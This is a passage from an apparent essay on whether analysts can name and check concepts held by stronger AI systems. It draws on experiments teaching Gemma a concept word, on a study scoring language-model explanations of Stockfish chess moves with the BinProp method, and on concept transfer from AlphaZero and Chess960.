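The new word did much better than the examples. But asking for a short answer produced likely answers slightly more often than asking for a likely one, so a large part of what Gemma learned may be that Gemini assigns short answers high probability. Gemma seems to have learned something more, because adding "likely" to "numerical" raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4% or 5%.

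Examples worked better than the new words for requests that Gemma could easily recognize. When the request was for short answers, 92% of the answers were short with examples, compared with 74% with the new word. The comparison also favors the new words because they were trained on hundreds of examples. In a separate test with ten examples per concept, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. An analyst with a strong enough reader may therefore be able to teach it a concept by showing it examples, without any training.

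### Naming, predicting and understanding

Someone can name a concept without being able to say when it applies, or recognize new cases without having a name for it. To understand the concept, they must also know why it works and when it would stop working. The grandmasters apparently got better at finding AlphaZero's moves without having a name for the idea behind them. The researchers had a name, "lack", that worked on two models, but most people would not have predicted short answers from the word alone.

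*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested whether explanations in ordinary chess terms predict anything. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to name a motif (a property such as "White has an extra pawn") and express it as a short program that returns true or false for any position.

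Press and Golubev showed the models four positions that followed from the better move and four that followed from a worse one. They then tested each motif on eight new positions of each kind, plus eight "nearby negatives", which begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three sets. One motif from Claude Fable 5 required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted every example but was also true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero. A model can fluently describe a real difference between two sets of positions that is unrelated to why the move is good.

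The BinProp method has a model propose motifs over 100 rounds. It keeps those that appear more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and don't overlap too much with motifs it already has. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best combine this general association with winning and a good fit to the positions at hand.

| Model | Asked directly, chess | With BinProp, chess | Asked directly, Go | With BinProp, Go |
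|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |

BinProp clearly helped, but the scores are still low. A program that answered at random would average about 0.35, because the lowest of three accuracies, each based on eight coin flips, is usually below a half. Real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so they often get a whole group of positions wrong at once. The scores are still somewhat informative, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better (correlation 0.66).

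Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 71%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. This suggests that even experts can't reliably tell which explanation of a stronger player's move is better, so their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

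Press and Golubev measure whether a motif separates good positions from bad ones, and they note that this differs from reproducing the engine's reasoning. BinProp does not use Stockfish's internals. Its motifs, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, mostly come from ordinary chess vocabulary, so it may explain a move well in human terms but leave out a concept that only the engine has.

Researchers could test whether a player understands an idea by changing the condition that makes it work. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, they could move Black's pawn from h6 back to h7. A player who had only learned that AlphaZero often makes surprising sacrifices would still give up the queen, while one who understood the idea would keep it. Systems can fail in a similar way. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that has a grandmaster-level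 rating of 2750 but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. It also notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess, so nobody knows whether AlphaZero's concepts, or the grandmasters' grasp of them, would survive such a change.

Chess researchers can run these tests because an engine can evaluate any position they invent. An analyst describing a stronger language model usually has no equivalent tool. If the model has developed a subtle way of simplifying proofs, a program may be able to check whether each proof is valid, but not whether the analyst's word for the habit fits. The analyst would have to judge the word by how well it predicts the model's answers, much as Mayne and colleagues judged self-explanations.
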